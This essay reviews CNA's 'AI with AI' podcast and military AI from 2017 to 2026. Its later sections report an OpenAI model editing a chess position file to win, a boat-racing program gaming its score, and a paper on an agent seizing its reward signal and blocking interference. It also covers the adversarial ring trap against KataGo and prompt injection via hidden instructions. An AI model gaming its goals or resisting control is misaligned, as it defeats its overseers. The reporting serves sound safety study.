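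The same episode covered a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, which recommended that the Pentagon improve its AI strategies. The previous November, the hosts had discussed a finding by CSET and MITRE, a research organisation, that the department already had many AI experts but that its personnel system hid them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the merger, where Martell testified, the opening speaker complained that the department's directives on AI and software seemed "to have made little progress".

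### China

Ilachinski's 2017 paper gives two reasons to take China seriously. That January, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence accepted as many papers from China as from the United States for its annual meeting. China had also announced that it intended to be the dominant AI power by 2030.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) with this rivalry in mind. In the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director describes its mission as maintaining the American advantage in AI. The commissioners warned that China could take the lead within a decade and wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Broyles and Ilachinski covered the commission's interim reports in 2020, its draft in February 2021 and the final version on 12 March.

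CNA's *Schrödinger's Slime Mold* describes the NSCAI's final report as more than 750 pages on how the United States must use AI "responsibly for national security and defense". The summary doesn't mention China. On 23 April the hosts covered an hour-long discussion of AI in the Defense Department between the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, and Robert Work, one of the commission's leaders. Judging by these summaries, the show treated the NSCAI mainly as a source of advice on adoption.

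On 4 June 2021, the podcast discussed Chinese research using figures from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The institute expected China to overtake the United States in 2023 in its share of the most-cited 1% of AI papers. This share is better evidence than a count of all papers, which would give trivial and important work equal weight. It is still weak evidence of military strength, because an army can fail to get discoveries from excellent nearby universities into its equipment. That February, the hosts had covered the study "Who Is Winning the AI Race", which used 30 measures and put the United States first.

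The American government then turned to the chips used to train large AI models. On 9 September 2022, AI with AI reported that the government had stopped NVIDIA and AMD from selling certain advanced processors to China and Russia. A developer can train a model on weaker chips but needs more of them and more electricity, so the restriction mainly makes large projects slower and more expensive. It does less to stop a military from running a small image-recognition program on a drone. The government imposed much broader controls that October, but they don't appear in the summaries of the podcast's remaining eight new episodes.

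The hosts' colleagues Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan joined them in November 2021 to discuss their research on Chinese AI and a preliminary study of "intelligentized warfare". Chinese strategists use this term for a future kind of war in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. CNA has since explored the idea in wargames, according to its 2025 brochure. Pollpeter returned in April 2022 to discuss what role, if any, Chinese technology played in Ukraine.

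### Russia

The podcast covered Russia more regularly, mostly through Sam Bendett and Jeff Edmonds of CNA's Russia Studies Program. In CNA's *DARPAs Are Forever* (2019), Bendett discussed the draft of Russia's national AI strategy. He returned in November 2020 to explain how the pandemic had disrupted the strategy and how Russian universities compared with others. In June 2021, he and Edmonds presented a long report on Russian AI that covered policy, money, infrastructure and current projects.

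On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bendett and Edmonds recorded an interview about Russia's autonomous systems and how it might use them. In July, Anya Fink, another CNA analyst, described how sanctions were affecting Russia's technology sector. Bendett and Edmonds reviewed the first four months of the war in August, and in November Bendett discussed commercial quadcopters, Iranian drones and a research centre run by the Wagner mercenary group.

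Russia's strategy was to build a national AI industry, but during the war its forces relied on foreign drones, many of them consumer products. People flew most of these drones by remote control, so their success is weak evidence of Russian AI capability. Displays at arms fairs are even weaker evidence. In August 2022 the hosts discussed a robot dog carrying a grenade launcher at a Russian arms show. It appeared to be a Chinese commercial model in a black cover.

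### Whether "race" is the right word

The hosts also reported Chinese claims that deserved caution. In July 2021 they covered a claim that Chinese AI pilots could beat human pilots in simulated dogfights, and in August 2022 a claim that a Chinese laboratory had built "mind-reading AI" to measure loyalty to the Communist Party. Broyles questioned the labels attached to China's drone carrier. The podcast responded "not quite, though" to a supposedly brain-like Chinese model. That doubt was justified because the researchers cited the model's 174 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which measure its size rather than how well it thinks.

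These doubts concern individual announcements, while the citation figures reflect thousands of papers, so the doubts do not show that China is far behind. The podcast also reported doubts about claims from other countries. When a French company said in 2022 that its bridge program had beaten eight world champions, the podcast's summary added that others objected to the methods. The examples show the danger of letting a rival's announcements set American priorities, which could happen if officials applied CNA's "Should I?" question carelessly.

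In March 2022 the hosts covered Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that Chinese and American researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. This collaboration doesn't fit well with the word "race", which also suggests that the competitors work separately towards the same finish. In their final episode the hosts discussed Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*, in which he argues that AI power depends on data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. A country can lead in one and trail in another. The United States, for instance, may have better chips while its military takes years to buy software that uses them. The summaries from mid-2020 onwards don't record either host endorsing or rejecting the idea of a race.

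### Maven and the Pentagon's AI organisation in 2026

In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the military's transformation by AI a race and ordered the department to become "AI-first". The Chief Digital and AI Office still exists, but the strategy treats AI as part of many ordinary systems instead of a separate product. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute compares this approach to electricity. He contrasts it with the Pentagon's habit of creating a central office for each new technology, and is waiting to see whether the Pentagon returns to that habit.

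The strategy gave the services tasks to finish in 30, 60 and 90 days. At the Air & Space Forces Association's *Accelerating AI* panel, an official said that the Department of the Air Force had catalogued about 460 of its data systems within the first 30 days and chosen six AI projects, though the strategy required only three. This is much faster than the 91 months in Ilachinski's paper, but listing systems and choosing projects are easier than the work that follows.

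Maven has outlasted the JAIC and expanded well beyond drone video. The United States has used it to support Ukraine and in the conflict with Iran, according to CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*. Google has signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that employees who object to it appear to have much less leverage than in 2018.

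## What AI can do, how it fails and what the hosts said of its risks

In August 2018 Larry Lewis published a CNA report on the dangers of AI in war, and Broyles interviewed him about it on the podcast. According to CNA, they discussed common fears that AI will destroy the world and that autonomous weapons are unethical, leave nobody accountable for their actions, and cannot tell combatants from civilians. The episode summary doesn't record how far Broyles agreed with Lewis's arguments.

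### Four fears about AI in war

Lewis (2018) argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that people are worrying about the wrong dangers. He compares the debate to a safety drive at BP that made employees put lids on their coffee cups, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had both expressed the fear that AI will destroy the world. That fear concerns general AI, a machine that could solve problems as broadly as a person can. Lewis replies that every AI system in use in 2018 was narrow. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but it had to relearn the game from scratch if the board size changed. He cites one researcher's estimate that general AI might be 50 to 250 years away.

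This reply depends on when general AI will arrive, and the evidence on that was thin. The estimate of 50 to 250 years is so wide that it mostly shows nobody knew. Lewis's argument gives no other reason for calm if general AI comes sooner, and he accepts that governments should think about it early.

In the report, Lewis treats the fear that autonomous weapons are unethical as a fear that they are "unlawful". He focuses on the Martens Clause, which has been in the laws of war since 1899 and appeals to humanity and "the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch had cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 68% of those with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Lewis answers that polls are a poor basis for law because opinions about new technology change, as they did about telephones and computers.

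But a lawful weapon can still be wrong, and doubts about polls don't answer the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Lewis also mentions that UN General Assembly resolutions, especially unanimous ones, might express the public conscience. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. That resolution is harder to dismiss than a poll, though it called for more talks and did not declare the weapons unlawful.

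Lewis sees no gap in accountability, because a narrow system cannot choose to commit a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, investigators can treat it like a cruise missile that went astray and work up the chain of command. Whoever decided to use the weapon is responsible if they could have anticipated the fault.

That condition is the weak point, because Lewis warns that some AI systems cannot be fully predicted and may change after testing. When people can foresee less of what a system will do, fewer of them can be blamed for it. Lewis could answer that using a weapon nobody can predict is negligent, but armed forces would then have to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

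Lewis says a machine's ability to tell fighters from civilians depends on the setting. It can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but would struggle to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a local man holding a gun in self-defence. Lewis would certify each weapon only for settings where it can make the distinction. The philosopher Robert Sparrow wants perfection, but Lewis points out that soldiers also kill civilians by mistake. He prefers a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine must pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

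This is a reasonable standard if battle resembles the test. But an enemy has strong reason to make battle different, for instance by disguising military vehicles as civilian ones or hiding among refugees.

Lewis concedes one danger in targeting. In "signature strikes" in Pakistan, the United States used drones to attack people who showed signs of belonging to militant groups, without knowing who they were. These strikes killed several hostages. Machine learning could apply the same method to much more data and make the reasons for each strike harder to check. Lewis wants governments to rule out AI for such strikes.

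Broyles and Lewis then turned to the practical risks in the report, including overconfidence in a system. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended an attack. The operator had information showing that the aircraft was not a missile, but he approved the shot, and the pilot died. Too little trust also causes problems, as when some troops in Iraq and Afghanistan left better equipment unused because they were unfamiliar with it. Lewis recommends training that shows operators how well a system performs.

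### Why AI is "far from a panacea"

Broyles and Ilachinski gave their own overview of AI in early 2019, in an episode recorded live as CNA's first AI panel of the year. They covered the history of AI, the hype, some hits and misses, and the challenges that make it "far from a panacea", according to AI with AI. The phrase may be the summary writer's description of their talk.

Two years later, the AI centre wrote in *AI Considerations for the Marine Corps*, a short CNA guide for officers, that AI "is not a panacea". The guide lists Lewis and Diane Vavrichek as its contacts, not Broyles. It describes four technical limitations, and the podcast covered examples of all four.

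Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system to fail when conditions differ slightly from those it was designed or trained for. In CNA's spring 2018 episode *Driverless Vehicles, Digital Yeast, and Montezuma’s Revenge*, the hosts discussed the first death caused by a driverless vehicle, an Uber test car that hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators later found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. A human driver would not need to identify her before braking. The hosts also compared AI with people, who bring background knowledge to a new video game, such as that ladders are for climbing.

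Explainability is the second item on CNA's list. In June 2022, AI with AI covered an algorithm that could identify a patient's race from X-ray and CT images. The researchers could not explain how it did so, even after correcting for differences such as body mass. This makes bias harder to prevent, because a hospital cannot remove information from an image without knowing where it is.

Bias often comes from unrepresentative data. In September 2020 the hosts reported that the US standards agency NIST had found that facial recognition still struggled to identify people of colour. That summer they had covered two wrongful arrests in Detroit that resulted from the technology.

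Manipulation matters most in war, because an enemy will attempt it. The hosts covered Dutch research in which large printed patches fooled software that detects military equipment in aerial images. They also discussed how researchers at the security company McAfee fooled a Tesla's camera with simple tricks, such as putting a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign so that the car read it as 85.

CNA's guide adds that when machines act very fast or in large numbers, a fault can spread quickly, possibly before anyone can intervene. It also says that even where AI works, it may be no better than the older method.

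In April 2021 the hosts covered a review that began with more than 2,200 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 and examined 62 closely. The review found that flawed methods or biased data made every model unfit for clinical use. That July they discussed a hospital warning system for sepsis that missed 67% of cases, though its developer contested the result. Hospitals can check such software against what happened to their patients, but an army in peacetime has far fewer outcomes to check.

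### The simulated dogfights

On 20 August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between eight AI programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual reality headset. The program won all five rounds, and according to AI with AI, the pilot never got into position to aim a valid shot.

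Broyles and Ilachinski spent a whole episode, about 18 minutes, on the contest and discussed its limitations. The summary doesn't list them, but several are clear from the contest's design. The simulator gave the program the exact position of the other aircraft, while a real pilot has to find it by eye and with imperfect sensors. The two sides used only guns, at close range, though modern fighters usually attack with missiles from much farther away. Heron's program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. The result showed that software could outmanoeuvre a good pilot in a narrow, well-defined task, but not whether it could fly a real aircraft safely.

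DARPA went on to test that. By April 2021 it had added new weapons and multiple aircraft to the simulation, the hosts reported. In December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, on 12 test flights totalling more than 17 hours, according to CNA. Safety pilots were aboard, and the test team found some differences from the simulations but no major problems. In September 2023, after the podcast had ended, the X-62A practised dogfights against a crewed F-16.

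After these flights, the objection that the software worked only in a simulator no longer held. The flights did not test whether it could decide which aircraft to attack or cope with an enemy who had studied it.

### How an amateur beat a top Go program

The podcast's last story was about Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player who had studied a top Go program. According to CNA, he won 14 of 15 games against it.

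Pelrine learned his method from another AI. He co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others. They trained a program only to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human. Their attacker could play as many games as it needed against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from whatever worked. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it had learned almost nothing about playing Go well, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

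In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A human beginner would see the danger, but KataGo keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save the ring. The researchers suspected that the network misjudges groups that form a closed loop, which are rare in normal games. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading programs, though less reliably.

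In 2024 some of the same researchers published *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, in which they tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that contained the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but the researchers could train a new attacker to beat each one, usually with another version of the ring.

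KataGo's millions of games against itself had not exposed the weakness, because no opponent in them tried to steer play toward it. This is an example of the testing problem that Ilachinski described in 2017. A commander can learn little from a high average score about how badly a system can fail, and an enemy will look for its worst failures.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Well before ChatGPT, the podcast covered language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, because it feared misuse. The hosts thought that decision was bigger news than the model, according to CNA's *A Mind Forever Voyaging Part 1*.

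They discussed its much larger successor, GPT-3, on 21 August 2020, in an episode about its implications and "how it is not an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Broyles ended with an analogy from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which he got mostly right, according to the podcast's summary. The episode's title, "Elementary, Dear GPT", refers to a story in which the engineer Geordi La Forge asks the ship's computer for an opponent who could defeat the android Data. The computer takes him literally and creates a self-aware villain. Broyles may have meant that the wording of a request matters a great deal, but the summary records only that he named the wrong character.

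Progress was quick over the next two years. In June 2021 the hosts reported that GPT-Neo, a free imitation of GPT-3, could solve about 15% of introductory programming problems. In February 2022 they covered DeepMind's AlphaCode, which performed about as well as the average entrant in programming competitions. The summary describes its approach as closer to brute force, since it generated huge numbers of candidate programs and filtered them.

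The same episode covered InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions by having people rank its answers. Users preferred its output about 70% of the time, though it could still be toxic. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT.

That summer, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google suspended and later fired him. On 2 July 2022 the hosts discussed the case, along with an article by two former Google researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that they had warned this would happen. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it will produce such descriptions whether or not it has feelings. LaMDA's statements were therefore poor evidence that it was sentient, though this does not rule out machine sentience.

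The hosts also followed a dispute about whether making models larger would keep improving them. In April 2022 they covered Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The next month they discussed Gato, a DeepMind model that could do more than 600 tasks, and a DeepMind researcher's claim that "the game is over" and only scale remained. Critics called the use of massive data in place of intelligence "alt intelligence".

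In January 2023 the hosts covered research on "emergent abilities", which seem to appear only when a model reaches a certain size. Researchers at Stanford argued later that year that many of the sudden jumps came from the way people scored the tests. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 59% of the time. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can therefore show a sudden jump even if the model's skill grew steadily. The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer, but better measurement could make it less surprising.

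AI with AI first covered ChatGPT on 16 December 2022, when it reported that Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because they looked good but were often wrong. In January the hosts discussed fake research abstracts written by ChatGPT, of which human reviewers spotted only 68%. They also discussed how criminals with no programming experience could use ChatGPT to create malicious tools. Ilachinski summarized ChatGPT stories in the last episode.

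### How much of this was AI safety?

Many researchers consider the danger that a capable system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend to be part of AI safety. The hosts discussed DeepMind's work on "technical AI safety" in the autumn of 2018, according to CNA's *Bots Without Ethics*. DeepMind divided the subject into specification (giving a system the goal people really want), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (understanding and controlling it).

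In a well-known failure of specification, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored higher than human players. The program worked correctly, but the score was a poor measure of winning.

In June 2021, the hosts covered DeepMind's paper *Reward is enough*, which presents the hypothesis that an agent learning to maximise a reward in a rich enough environment will develop all the abilities of general intelligence. A squirrel that wants food, for example, needs to see, remember where it buried nuts, and deal with other squirrels. The next month, they covered replies by Herbert Roitblat and Steven Byrnes. Roitblat argued that reward can only select among possible solutions, and that the paper doesn't explain where these come from.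 Byrnes argued that some parts of a mind need separate training signals. If the part that predicts the future also learned from reward, it might come to expect whatever was pleasant. His essay also considered AI systems that deceive their makers, which the original hypothesis doesn't address.

The podcast addressed the danger most directly in *Keep Watching the AIs!*, on 23 September 2022. The hosts discussed a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. According to the podcast, the three argued that dire predictions about advanced AI might not have gone far enough. They imagine an agent that receives its reward as a number on a screen. The agent cannot tell at first whether its goal is to do what people want or to make the number go up, so it experiments. Once it finds that changing the number directly also works, it has a reason to take control of the screen and stop anyone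 from interfering. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent can plan well and outwit people who try to stop it. The summary mentions the assumptions but not whether either host accepted them.

In about 100 summaries from July 2020 to February 2023, this is the only item plainly about an AI system with the wrong goal. Other items come close. InstructGPT was meant to make a model do what people ask. OpenAI's work on summarising books, which the hosts covered in October 2021, partly studied how people can supervise tasks too long for them to check, but the show's summary presents it as a way to improve summaries. Most of the risks on the show were failures, biases or misuse. In April 2022, for example, the hosts covered researchers who had modified a drug-discovery program to propose chemical weapons. The program did as they asked and proposed 40,000 possible weapons.

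CNA used the term in a similarly practical way. In *AI Safety*, Lewis (2019) uses it to mean preventing civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces and accidental escalation. He complains that safety can look like the "forgotten stepchild of ethics" at the Pentagon, and he refers in passing to the "non-existent threat of Terminators". The general risks he lists are bias, unpredictability and tampering. Unpredictability could include a system with the wrong goal, but Lewis proposes handling it with better requirements, testing and legal reviews.

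### Which cautions still hold in late 2026

The distinction between narrow and general AI is no longer sharp. In 2018 Lewis said that real military applications would be narrow. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the US military has reportedly used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude through Maven, in Operation Absolute Resolve and the war with Iran. ARI considers this spread of modern AI into many kinds of operation a more urgent issue than autonomy.

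Doubts about what AI can do are also out of date. In December 2021 the hosts discussed mathematicians who had used machine learning to find new results about knots, and a researcher who played down the achievement. The software identified possible patterns, and people proved the theorems. AI models now prove major theorems themselves and can carry out software projects that would take a skilled person days. CNA's 2021 warning that AI struggles with unstructured tasks is now much less true, although the hosts were right that GPT-3 was not a general intelligence.

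The danger of unintended goals has become more practical. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told an OpenAI model to win at chess against a much stronger program. In some games the model edited the file that stored the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position. Lewis had argued that narrow AI is a tool because it has no will or intent. The chess model needed neither to act in this way, because it had an instruction to win and access to the file, and the testers had not ruled out editing it.

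CNA's four limitations still apply, sometimes in new forms. A language model can explain its answer in fluent English, but the explanation may not match how it produced the answer. An enemy can now manipulate a model without a printed patch, by hiding instructions in a document that an analyst might ask the model to summarise. Bias and brittleness are harder to spot in a model that is right most of the time.

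The warning about overconfidence may have held up best. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and War* traces AI errors to the training data, the algorithm or the user's interpretation of the result, and recommends that the Pentagon develop tools to measure them. An officer using a language model may have to check a long, persuasive report without enough time to read the sources, whereas the Patriot operator in 2003 had only one recommendation to check and had information that contradicted it.
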